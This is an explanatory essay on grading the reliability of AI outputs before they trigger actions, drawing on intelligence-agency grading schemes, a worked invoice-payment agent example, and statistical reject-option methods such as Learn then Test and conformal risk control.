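# Grading the reliability of AI outputs before they are allowed to drive actions

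## How intelligence agencies grade sources, claims and judgements

Reliability grading of AI outputs means giving each output a mark that shows how far to trust it, and using that mark to decide what happens next. The output may be a warning about a patient, a match between a face and a police photograph, or a software agent's plan to delete a batch of files. If the mark is good enough, the action goes ahead without review. Otherwise, a person reviews the output first or it is discarded. Any rule that uses a grade or score to choose between these outcomes is a *gate*.

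Intelligence agencies have graded doubtful material since the Second World War, so their practice is the obvious model to examine. They take in reports from informants, intercepted calls, satellites and newspapers. Many of these reports are incomplete, some are planted, and the person who must rely on a report is rarely the one who obtained it. Collectors grade the source and the claim separately for each incoming report. Later, analysts who write a finished assessment use a standard term to state how probable their judgement is, and often rate separately how well founded it is.

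### The Admiralty Code

The marks on incoming reports come from British naval intelligence. Ewen Montagu, a wartime officer there, credited them to Admiral John Godfrey, then head of the Naval Intelligence Division, according to Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability*. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, from the intelligence-methods newsletter pangearesearch, dates the system to 1939 and explains that too many reports were arriving from ships, agents and allied services for anyone to attach a lengthy written caveat to each. NATO later adopted the scheme as a standard. The descriptions below follow Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*. Letters and numbers share rows only to save space, so an A does not have to be paired with a 1.

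| Source grade | Meaning | Claim grade | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, completely reliable | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a record of complete reliability | 1, confirmed | Independent sources confirm it; consistent with other information |
| B, usually reliable | Minor doubt; valid information most of the time | 2, probably true | Unconfirmed, but consistent with other information |
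| C, fairly reliable | Doubt, but some valid information in the past | 3, possibly true | Unconfirmed; agrees with some of the other information |
| D, not usually reliable | Significant doubt, but some valid information in the past | 4, doubtful | Unconfirmed but possible; no other information on the subject |
| E, unreliable | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competence; a record of invalid information | 5, improbable | Unconfirmed; other information contradicts it |
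| F, cannot be judged | No basis for grading the source | 6, cannot be judged | No basis for grading the claim |

An officer on the collecting side assigns both marks. The reader is usually an analyst elsewhere who has never met the source and may never learn the source's name, so the analyst relies on the marks in place of the collector's knowledge of the source.

A report graded B2 comes from a source with a mostly good record, and its claim fits what the agency already knows but has not been confirmed by an independent source. A report graded A5 comes from a source with a spotless record, but other information contradicts its claim. The source may have been deceived, or the other information may be wrong, and the reader has to find out which. F6 means that the officer has no basis for judging either the source or the claim. Readers can easily mistake it for the worst grade because it sits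 in the bottom corner of the sheet, but a source with a bad record and a contradicted claim would be graded E5. F6 is the most frequent combination in work with openly available material such as social media posts, according to pangearesearch.

NATO doctrine, which Icard quotes, requires officers to assess the source and the claim independently, though in experiments they have often failed to do so. The two are kept separate because a source's good record makes a new report more believable but cannot show that it is right. An adversary can also manufacture a good record. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how agencies draw knowledge from human informants, describes how an adversary can feed analysts a stream of true but trivial reports through one source, then slip in a single damaging falsehood. The essay also faults the code for providing no way to combine its separate marks for source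 and claim.

The essay's remedy is Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It treats the claim grade as a rough statement of how probable the claim was before this report, and the source grade as a rough statement of how probable the report would be if the claim were true. The two then combine as follows:

P(claim, given the report) = P(report, if the claim is true) × P(claim) ÷ P(report)

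Suppose, as an invented example of an A5, that earlier information gives a claim a 2% chance of being true, and that an excellent source would report it 95% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. The overall chance of receiving the report is then 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or 0.068, and the chance that the reported claim is true is 0.019 ÷ 0.068, or about 28%. The report has made the claim fourteen times as probable as before, but it is still more likely false than true. An officer who writes "A5" leaves the reader to do this calculation without any of the figures it requires. The code also doesn't show whether a B3 deserves more trust than a C2.

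### Words for probability and ratings for confidence

Agencies mark finished assessments differently, partly because of a failure over Iraq. In October 2002 the American agencies issued a joint estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. According to the National Intelligence University, the estimate contained confidence language that nobody had explained. The search after the 2003 invasion found no such weapons. In 2004 Congress required evaluators to check, among other things, whether intelligence products properly expressed uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, wrote that requirement into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007.

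The revised directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets out seven bands of probability, each with two terms to choose from. Analysts who express a probability in words must use these terms. Britain has its own scale, the Probability Yardstick. Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's assessment arm, developed the original in the early 2000s, and an updated version has since spread across the British assessment community. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) maintains the scale and, with a small team inside the Joint Intelligence Organisation, sets professional standards for more than 1,700 government analysts. The British figures here come from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

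| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
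| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

The two scales are similar, and neither has a term for certainty, but they are not interchangeable. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The American bands meet at their edges, while the British bands have gaps between them, so the British scale has no term for an exactly even chance.

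PHIA explains that it uses words instead of figures because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is. Each word has a fixed range to stop analysts from writing that something "might" happen and committing to nothing. Analysts may not follow the scales closely, however. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he or she wrote and edited used the directive's framework, and proposes cutting its seven bands to four. This is one person's recollection, not a survey, but it is a reason not to assume that "likely" in an American assessment always means 55–80%.

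Confidence is separate from probability. A meteorologist with a century of records may put the chance of rain on a June day at 30%, and a political analyst may give the same chance that a new dictator sacks his army chief this month. A single new report could move the analyst's figure to 5% or 80%, but hardly anything would move the meteorologist's. Agencies express this difference as a *confidence level*, customarily high, moderate or low. ODNI bases confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. The directive gives "high confidence" as an example but defines no set of levels.

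Britain has a more formal procedure, the Analytical Confidence Rating. Analysts choose High, Moderate or Low using an evaluation tool that covers the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They then state where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where they can, what would reduce it. This statement may well be more useful to readers than the rating, since they cannot tell from "Moderate" alone whether the sources are thin or the situation is changing daily.

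Readers easily take "high confidence" to mean "very probable". To prevent this, ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Some critics doubt that the separation works or that it helps readers.

### One report, from the quay to the minister

An invented example shows when each grade is given. A clerk in a foreign harbour office tells a British intelligence officer that a freighter, the *Marisol*, will sail on Thursday with missile parts under a cargo of fertiliser.

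The officer first grades the clerk as a source. The clerk's reports over the past three years have mostly been accurate, but last spring the clerk confused two ships, so the officer gives the clerk a B. The officer then grades the claim a 2, because satellite pictures of guarded lorries at the same quay fit the story but no other source has mentioned missile parts. If an intercepted call between two people who don't know the clerk had named the same cargo, the officer would have raised the claim to 1 and left the clerk at B.

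An analyst in London reads the B2 report alongside the satellite pictures, the shipping company's history and an F6 message from an anonymous caller who insists that the ship carries only fertiliser. The analyst concludes that it is "highly likely" that the *Marisol* will sail with missile parts on board, which means roughly 80–90% on the Yardstick. The analyst bases this estimate on all the evidence, and no table converts B2 into that range. With different evidence alongside it, the same B2 report might have contributed to a judgement of "unlikely".

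The analyst then rates confidence as Moderate, because the case relies on one human source and the sailing date has already moved twice. The analyst adds that pictures of the loading would raise the rating. A colleague reviews the draft, and the assessment goes to the minister.

The minister sees "highly likely", "Moderate" and a few sentences of explanation. The B2 is probably no longer shown, but it is still on record. PHIA's Common Analytical Standards (2025) require analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each product, with notes that identify the main evidence for every judgement and any contradictory information that affects it. An auditor could use these to trace the minister's page back to the clerk, and to the caller who disagreed. American practice differs slightly in that ODNI has analysts describe the quality of their sources in words, considering factors such as access,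 motive, possible bias and the age of the information.

### What a gate would have to add

At this point nobody has permission to board the ship. The minister can send the navy, ask another country to inspect the cargo at its next port, wait for better pictures or do nothing. That choice depends on maritime law, relations with the ship's owners and how bad each kind of mistake would be, none of which the grades cover.

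The omission is deliberate. ODNI says the American agencies inform decisions and do not make policy recommendations. The UK government's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* likewise calls for a product that can "assist and inform" the customer's decision. PHIA tells analysts to resist any pressure to shape an assessment around a policy or operational aim. It presents the confidence rating as a help to readers who must decide how much weight to give an assessment. In this system, a person always decides whether to act on a graded assessment.

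A gate removes the minister from the decision, or at least involves them only in the cases that fail, so somebody must write down in advance how to make the judgements the minister would have made. The rule needs a ranking of grades, so that it treats a B3 and a C2 consistently, and a policy for F6, which is neither good nor bad. It also needs a *threshold*, the lowest score at which the gate lets an output through, which should depend on the action. Suppose that boarding an innocent ship would be nine times as harmful as letting a guilty one sail. Boarding then makes sense only if the probability of guilt exceeds 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%, and the analyst's "highly likely" is not enough. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would fall to 50% and "highly likely" would be enough.

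Each probability term also covers a band, so a gate that acts on everything an American analyst calls "likely" treats a 56% judgement the same as a 79% one. A minister can ring the analyst and ask for a more precise estimate, but an automatic rule can use only the word it was given.

### Four terms and 100 containers

The grade for an AI output is often a number, called a *confidence score*, that should track the chance that the output is correct. Suppose a system uses shipping papers to identify what each of 100 containers holds, and scores each answer. Customs officers want to accept some of the answers without opening the containers. As a trial, they open all 100 and count the correct answers.

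| Confidence score | Answers | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 30 |

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of cases that prove correct. It is perfect here, with shares of 95% (38 of 40), 70% (28 of 40) and 20% (4 of 20).

If the officers set the threshold at 90%, the gate passes the 40 answers in the top row, two of which are wrong. The share of outputs that pass without review is the *coverage*, which here is 40%. The officers still have to open the other 60 containers, and the system was right about 32 of them. Lowering the threshold to 60% doubles coverage to 80% but raises the number of wrong answers that pass from two to 14. Every threshold involves a trade-off between checking and error, but with a better score, fewer wrong answers pass for the same amount of checking.

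A score is better in this sense when it has higher *discrimination*, which is how well it separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. A common measure is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, counting a tie as half. Perfect separation gives 100%, and an uninformative score gives 50%. The figure for the containers is about 83%.

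Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. Suppose a forecaster knows the *base rate*, the overall frequency of correct answers, which is 70 in 100, and writes "70%" on every container without looking at the papers. Exactly 70% of the answers turn out correct, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, like the system. But the scores are useless for a gate, because any threshold up to 70% lets through all 100 answers, including the 30 errors, and any higher threshold lets through none. Discrimination is 50%, because every comparison between a correct and a wrong answer is a tie.

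The base rate is still useful. In *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, a paper from the methodology lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, Jackisch (2026) argues that analysts often give base rates too little weight. He also argues that base rates cannot replace analysis, because an analyst may know facts about the case that justify a departure. He proposes starting from the base rate and letting the level of analytic confidence determine how far the final probability may move towards the analyst's own estimate. Confidence would then be part of the calculation, whereas current practice states it beside the probability and leaves the reader to interpret it.

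A system can also rank its answers well but attach the wrong probabilities to them. Suppose an overconfident version of the container system writes 99%, 90% and 60% where the original wrote 95%, 70% and 20%. The order of the answers has not changed, so discrimination is still 83%. But an officer who trusted these numbers and passed everything at 90% or above would expect about four errors among 80 answers and would get 14. This fault is much easier to fix than the lazy forecaster's. Once the officers have opened enough containers, they can relabel "90%" as "70%", whereas relabelling cannot separate 100 answers that all carry the same number.

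These tests suit some of the agencies' marks better than others. Anyone with a record of outcomes can check whether events that British analysts called "highly likely" happened 80–90% of the time. Admiralty grades discriminate if B2 reports prove true more often than D4 reports, but the grades have no percentages attached, so they cannot be well or badly calibrated until someone counts how often reports with each grade prove true. A confidence level is not a forecast of how often a judgement will be right, so the closest available test is whether high-confidence judgements change less than low-confidence ones when new information arrives.

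## The case for grading AI outputs the way agencies grade reports

The analyst who assessed the *Marisol* never met the harbour clerk and had to rely on the two marks on the report. People who receive answers from an AI system are in a similar position. A large AI model reaches its answers through billions of arithmetic steps that do not translate into reasons a person can check. If the system explains itself, the explanation is one more output from the same source. From outside, the user can see how often the system has been right on this kind of task and what else supports this particular answer. Agency-style grading suits this situation because it gives the system's record a *source grade* and the support for the answer a *claim grade*, as in the Admiralty Code.

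A single combined mark would hide which problem the user has. If an accounts system misreads one invoice in ten, the company needs a better system. Even a system that reads every invoice perfectly can't detect a forgery by reading alone, so only a check against other records will help. The two grades also change at different speeds, because a model's record stops being a safe guide when the developer releases a new version, while the support for one payment can change in an afternoon if a delivery note turns up.

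In one respect the scheme suits AI better than it suits spies. A company can run a model on 1,000 past cases to see how often it would have been right, which no agency can do with the clerk and 1,000 old cargoes. But a developer can replace a model overnight and keep its name, whereas the clerk remains the same person. A model's good record on one task may also be a poor guide to its reliability on another. An AI source grade therefore has to apply to a particular version doing a particular task, which is narrower than a grade for a person or a newspaper.

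### What British officials wanted before they would act

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how analysts should present AI findings to ministers and senior officials. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study, which the researchers carried out for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Over seven months they held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mainly analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional election threat using invented but technically plausible results from an AI classification system.

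The officials scrutinised the AI results much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. Some asked how the system had performed in the past and how its developers had trained and tested it. All of them were uneasy about results from a model that nobody could interpret, and they wanted confirmation from sources that people could interpret. They generally trusted AI more to identify events than to explain causes. An AI finding was enough for them to open an investigation or decide where to look next, but they would not take high-stakes action on it alone.

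These reactions fit the two-part scheme fairly well. A source grade would address the questions about past performance, and the non-AI confirmation that participants demanded would improve a claim grade. The split between events and causes suggests that source grades should differ by task. One model might earn a B for spotting a network of fake accounts and an F for explaining who is behind it. But the evidence is thin. Sixteen people discussed one imaginary case, knowing that researchers were watching. The exercise recorded what made them comfortable and could not show whether grades would have improved their decisions.

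Hughes and colleagues also propose a way to condense the technical evidence. Analysts would use measures such as error rates and the origin of the training data to rate the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, then merge the two ratings into one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would influence the analyst's choice of probability term and confidence statement. Because both of the original ratings describe the model, the merged rating is close to a source grade. Analysts would consider corroboration later, when they compare the AI result with other intelligence, but they would not give it the separate grade that a supporter of two-part grading would want.

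The study recommends standard terms for the limitations of AI, written by PHIA, and guidance on when an assessment must disclose that AI contributed to it. It also calls for a formal accreditation programme with central requirements for robustness, security, transparency and known bias. Each organisation would then test systems on the specific problems it planned to use them for. Decision-makers would get basic training, plain assessments with technical detail on request, and optional expert briefings before high-stakes meetings.

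### What the agencies have adopted since

It is unclear how much of this Britain has adopted. PHIA published its Common Analytical Standards in March 2025, eleven months after the study. They set general requirements such as independence, clarity and auditability. The agencies may have their own AI terminology or accreditation scheme, but they are not obliged to publish either.

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) proposes a revision of Directive 203, which sets the analytic standards for American intelligence agencies. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst then on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, worked out what a generative AI tool would have to do to meet two of the directive's nine tradecraft standards. One of the two requires analysts to separate underlying information from assumptions and judgements. Suppose a surveillance team reports that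 a suspected spy drove through stop lights and went the wrong way up a one-way street. The tool should pass on those facts with a citation. If it adds that the suspect was trying to shake off surveillance, it should mark that as an interpretation and cite its basis.

Under McMahon's proposed paragraph for the directive, analysts who use generative AI should "rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The proposal also includes a standing working group on AI and analytic standards, and a "pre-mortem" in which one committee imagines how agencies will use an AI tool and another works out how that use could contribute to an intelligence failure. It doesn't grade AI output, because the human analyst remains responsible for everything in the assessment. Still, separating fact from interpretation would make it easier to grade claims.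 For example, a second report can much more easily confirm or contradict that a driver ran a stop light than that the driving was "evasive".

As of spring 2025, ODNI's text of Directive 203 did not mention AI. Some doubt that the directive needs additions, and an essay in The Cipher Brief argues that turning analytic standards into formal administrative rules has already increased the risk of over-correction.

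In December 2024 ODNI issued Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which tells analysts how to cite public and commercial information and also covers classification models and generative AI, Federal News Network reported. Pangea Research, in a guide for practitioners, reads the standard as treating an AI tool much like a human source. In this reading, the model's training data corresponds to the source's access to information, its accuracy rate to the source's reliability, and its known failures and biases to the source's limitations. The details to record include the model version, its settings, the origin of its training data and its measured performance, according to Zubic's *ICS 206–01*. Chris Rasmussen, ODNI's senior adviser on open-source intelligence, explained in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that analysts may increasingly use inferences,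 judgements and scores from AI, and need to be able to cite how a system arrived at them.

So the standard requires much of the information needed to grade a source, but it requires a description rather than a grade. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason's post on the blog of the software company Babel Street, explains that each citation must include a short narrative about the source's quality or credibility. Mason's example for generative AI includes the platform's name and the prompt, which requests a formal report on Beijing and its history with citations from *National Geographic*. A reader could rerun the prompt but would learn nothing about how often the platform gets history wrong.

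The broadest official rules are in ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive signed on 17 January. It orders a central registry of the agencies' AI models and requires each agency to approve a system for its intended use. Agencies must keep testing for unexpected shifts in performance and give at least 30 days' notice of planned changes that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. Anyone who receives data that AI produced or substantially influenced should be told so, for example by a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. A source grade would fit naturally into a registry entry, but the directive does not require one. The directive's current standing is uncertain because ODNI later amended it to reflect the new administration's executive orders, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums* page has carried a notice that intelligence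 policies are under review for compliance with executive direction.

The American rules produce *advisory labels*, which are marks or warnings that people should heed but can ignore. Under Directive 505, staff remain responsible for decisions they make with AI and must be able to reject its recommendations. Supporters of graded gates want a stronger control, a *binding gate*, which the workflow enforces so that nobody has to remember to obey it. Agencies have published no example of one, so an illustration has to come from a more ordinary setting.

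### An agent that proposes payments

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, to read suppliers' invoices and propose payments. A proposal is an error if it has the wrong supplier, amount or bank account. To keep its grading scheme small, the company uses four letters and four numbers from the Admiralty Code, with roughly their original meanings, and leaves out the middle grades.

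| Source grade | Record of this model version on this kind of invoice | Claim grade | Support for this payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fewer than 0.5% errors | 1 | Matches a purchase order, the bank account on file and an independent record of delivery |
| B | 0.5–3% errors | 2 | Matches a purchase order and the bank account on file, but no record of delivery yet |
| E | More than 3% errors | 5 | A company record contradicts it |
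| F | Too few checked invoices to judge | 6 | No company record to compare it with |

The payment software looks up the pair of grades in a matrix. If the entry is "pay", the software sends the money without human review. If it is "review", the software sends the proposal to a clerk, who may approve it. If it is "reject", the software discards the proposal, and a clerk processes the invoice from scratch.

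| | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pay | Pay | Review | Review |
| B | Pay | Review | Review | Review |
| E | Review | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| F | Review | Review | Review | Review |

The agent has a B for typed invoices. It reads an £840 bill for printer paper that matches a purchase order, the supplier's bank account on file and a delivery note signed by the warehouse, so the bill is graded B1 and the software pays it. The next invoice comes from the same supplier but gives a new bank account, so it is graded B5. The agent may have read every digit correctly, but changing the account number is a common way to steal a payment, so a clerk rings the supplier on a phone number the company already holds. The third invoice is a plumber's handwritten bill for an emergency repair. Nobody has tested the agent on handwriting and there is no purchase order, so the bill is graded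 F6 and goes to a clerk.

The claim grade must come from records that the agent did not create or choose. If the agent misreads an invoice and then searches for a purchase order that fits its reading, it may find a false match. The agent's statement that it is "99% sure" cannot raise the claim grade either, because the agent is the source of the claim. It is harder to say whether a second AI model could supply independent support.

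Some arithmetic shows what the second grade adds. Suppose two agents each propose 1,000 payments. The agent graded B gets 2% wrong, and the agent graded E gets 10% wrong. Suppose also that 95% of correct proposals and 10% of wrong ones earn a claim grade of 1.

| Agent | Proposals graded 1 | Of which wrong | Other proposals | Of which wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, 2% wrong | 933 | 2 (0.2%) | 67 | 18 (27%) |
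| E, 10% wrong | 865 | 10 (1.2%) | 135 | 90 (67%) |

Suppose that a review costs £10 and always catches an error, while a wrong payment costs £2,000. Review is worth its cost when the chance of error exceeds 10 ÷ 2,000, or 0.5%. With only the source grade, the company would see a 2% error rate for the B agent and review all 1,000 proposals, at a cost of £10,000. With both grades, it can pay the 933 proposals graded B1, where the error rate is 0.2%, and review the other 67. The two wrong payments cost £4,000 and the reviews £670, so the total falls by more than half. The source grade also matters, because the E agent's proposals are wrong 1.2% of the time even when graded 1. That is above the 0.5% threshold, so under the matrix a clerk reviews E1 proposals.

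The result depends heavily on the assumed figures. If the supposedly independent record shared the agent's mistakes, all 20 of the B agent's wrong proposals might be graded 1 and paid without review, costing £40,000. If a wrong payment cost £50,000, review would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.02%, so a clerk would have to review B1 proposals too. A company would therefore need to cap the payments the matrix can release, or use a stricter matrix for large ones.

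### Where a newly released model should start

Participants in the study by Hughes and colleagues asked how a model without a track record could earn credibility. In the Admiralty Code, such a source gets an F. Nobody knows enough about a new model to start it at C as a cautious average. Starting it at E would treat it as a proven failure, and the invoice matrix would then discard every proposal without a claim grade of 1. At F, a clerk reviews everything, and each review adds to the record that could justify a better grade.

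An agent with error rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of processing *n* randomly chosen invoices without a mistake. That chance is about 5% for 100 invoices at a 3% error rate, and for 600 invoices at a 0.5% error rate. So if the company accepts a 5% risk of overrating an agent that got lucky, it can give a B after 100 checked invoices without an error and an A after 600. A single error raises the requirement for an A to about 950. Decent agents will often need more reviews than the minimum, because one that errs 2% of the time has only a 13% chance of getting its first 100 invoices right.

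A company with good archives can do much of this before the model goes live by running it on old invoices whose correct payments are known, which could take an afternoon. Old invoices will not include new kinds of fraud or a new supplier's layout, so the company should also do some live checking before it lets the model pay anything by itself.

A new version of a model needs its own grade, even if the developer reports better test results. The new version can improve on average and still do worse on one supplier's format, and the developer's tests are unlikely to include that supplier. The accreditation that the Turing Institute study proposes could rule out insecure or badly documented models, but it would not measure the error rate on this company's invoices. An old grade may help the company decide which models to test first.

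Grades should also expire. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models deteriorated over time in 91% of cases, as the data they processed in use drifted from their training data. A company could continue to have a clerk check a random sample of B1 payments, and return the agent to F if errors rise or the developer changes the model.

This approach is practical for a firm that handles thousands of invoices a month. A firm that handles 50 a month and has no usable archive would need a year of perfect results before it could give the model an A, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model. For a task that comes up five times a year, such as checking the accounts of a company the firm might buy, the model would stay at F and a person would review every output.

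## The case for measured error rates instead of grades

The letters in the invoice company's matrix stood for measured error rates. A B meant the agent got between 0.5% and 3% of invoices wrong, so one letter covered a sixfold difference in risk. Supporters of a statistical approach see no reason to convert these rates into letters. They would score each output, check a sample of outputs against the right answers, and let an output drive an action only if errors among similar outputs are rare enough for that action. Corroboration needs no separate grade either, because a match with a purchase order can count toward the score like any other fact about the invoice.

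### The cost of a mistake and the cost of a check

The idea is older than modern AI. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input. As stated in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the rule is that if a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, the system should decline whenever the probability of its most likely answer is 1 − c or less.

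The same reasoning works in money. Suppose that a review costs r and always catches an error, while a wrong action costs L. If an output has probability p of being correct, acting on it without review costs (1 − p) × L on average, and reviewing it costs r. Acting without review is cheaper when

(1 − p) × L < r, or equivalently p > 1 − r/L

If a review costs $5 and a mistake costs $500, the threshold for acting without review is 1 − 5/500, or 0.99. If the mistake costs only $50, the threshold falls to 0.90. An output with a 95% chance of being correct should therefore go to a reviewer in the first case and straight through in the second. The 90% threshold for boarding the *Marisol* came from a different comparison, because the minister's alternative was to let the ship go, not to pay for a check.

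A gate's decision depends only on which side of the threshold an output falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If the threshold is 0.80, the gate treats probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 the same. A grade with two tiers could therefore work, but the boundary between them has to move whenever r or L changes.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that 1 − r/L is the only threshold that minimises expected cost when the probabilities are accurate. It also proves that a constant bias in the probabilities raises the cost, because an overconfident system acts too often and an underconfident one wastes reviewers' time.

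They then tested whether language models apply a sensible threshold on their own. Eight models predicted outcomes such as hotel cancellations and loan approvals. Each prompt included the measured accuracy of a simple rule for cases of that kind, and the model chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. The researchers used these choices to estimate the accuracy at which each model would pass the case to a person half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, and neither size nor model family predicted the figure.

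In another test, a wrong action cost four times as much as escalation, which puts the right threshold at 75%. GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice 65% of the time when the prompt did not mention costs, and 87% of the time when the prompt mentioned them and the model reasoned for longer. Newer models may well do better, but calculating the threshold takes only one division and one subtraction, so a company can keep it in ordinary software outside the model.

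### When nobody can price the mistake

A hospital may refuse to put a number on the harm of a missed tumour but still be able to name the error rate it would tolerate among scans that no doctor checks. *Selective prediction* accepts as many outputs as it can without exceeding a limit of this kind. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares this approach with Chow's, and credits Geifman and El-Yaniv with showing in 2017 how to add it to an already trained classifier. The developer needs only a measure of uncertainty and a search for the right threshold.

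*Learning to defer* also considers the reviewer who receives the cases that the gate holds back. Reviewers make mistakes too, and a system can learn from past cases when a person would do better. If the reviewer is right with probability h, a review costs r + (1 − h) × L on average, and acting without one is cheaper when p > h − r/L. For the $500 mistake, a reviewer who is right 95% of the time lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.94. If the threshold stayed at 0.99, the reviewer would receive some cases that the system handles better.

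All these rules require the true value of p, and a confidence score is only an estimate of it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate for scores that a system has estimated from data. AI scores are often wrong, so customs officers have to open containers to learn the error rate. If the scores were true probabilities, officers could calculate it without opening any, because 40 answers at 95% would imply two errors.

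### Learn then Test

A company can use the score only to rank outputs, without reading it as a probability. It collects a sample of past outputs, finds out which were correct, and counts the errors above each possible threshold. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, choose their thresholds this way and state that they offer no guarantee about the error rate on later answers. A threshold can look good on the sample by luck, and this is more likely when someone tries 200 thresholds and keeps the best-looking one. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found that rule-of-thumb policies for language models exceeded their error targets in 7.5–12.5% of settings.

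*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) replaces this search with a series of statistical tests. The user chooses in advance α, the highest tolerable error rate among accepted outputs, and δ, the tolerable chance that the procedure approves a threshold that breaks this limit. For each candidate threshold, the method calculates a p-value, which is the probability that a sample would contain as few errors as the observed one if the true error rate were α. The threshold passes if its p-value is small enough.

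Suppose, as an invented example, that a company has checked 1,000 outputs and sets both α and δ at 5%.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Chance of so few errors if the true rate were 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.90 | 400 | 11 | 2.75% | 1.9% |
| 0.80 | 600 | 24 | 4% | 15% |

The company tests the strictest threshold first and moves down the table until one fails. The thresholds 0.95 and 0.90 pass because their p-values are below 5%. The threshold 0.80 fails even though its observed error rate is below the limit, because a system with a true error rate of 5% would have an observed rate this low about 15% of the time. So the company sets the gate at 0.90, which gives 40% coverage.

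Stopping at the first failure guards against accepting a threshold that passed by luck, but the company must fix the order of testing before it looks at the results. It could instead divide δ by the number of candidates, but then each p-value here would have to be below 1.7%. Only the 0.95 threshold would pass, and coverage would halve. If no candidate passes, *Learn then Test* returns no threshold, and everything goes to review.

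The method guarantees that the approved threshold keeps the true error rate at or below α in at least 1 − δ of the samples a company might have drawn. In one of the paper's image-recognition experiments, δ was 10% and the system exceeded its limits in 10% of random splits of the data, the most the guarantee allows.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simpler method with a weaker promise. It again starts from labelled outputs and counts the wrong ones that each threshold would let through. It then adds one imaginary error, to allow for the worst that the next output could do, and picks the most lenient threshold for which

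(wrong outputs let through + 1) ÷ (labelled outputs + 1) ≤ α

The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the labelled cases and the new case is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to be any member of the set containing all of these cases, so its expected loss is at most the average loss over that set, which the formula keeps below α.

In the invented example, the threshold 0.80 lets through 24 errors, and (24 + 1) ÷ 1,001 is 2.5%. Conformal risk control would therefore accept 0.80 under a 5% limit, whereas *Learn then Test* rejected it. The results differ mostly because this formula counts errors as a share of all outputs, including those that went to review, while the earlier test counted them as a share of accepted outputs. Under the formula, a gate that accepted only nine of the 1,000 outputs, all of them wrong, would still satisfy a 1% limit.

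A company usually cares about the error rate among the outputs it acts on, but it cannot simply use that rate as the loss. The proof requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, and this rate can rise if a stricter threshold removes correct answers. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that the method can then miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to such cases, provided that the procedure for choosing a threshold is stable, meaning that one extra data point would barely change the threshold. A 2025 method called LEC, cited in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), also targets errors among selected outputs.

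### What the guarantee leaves open

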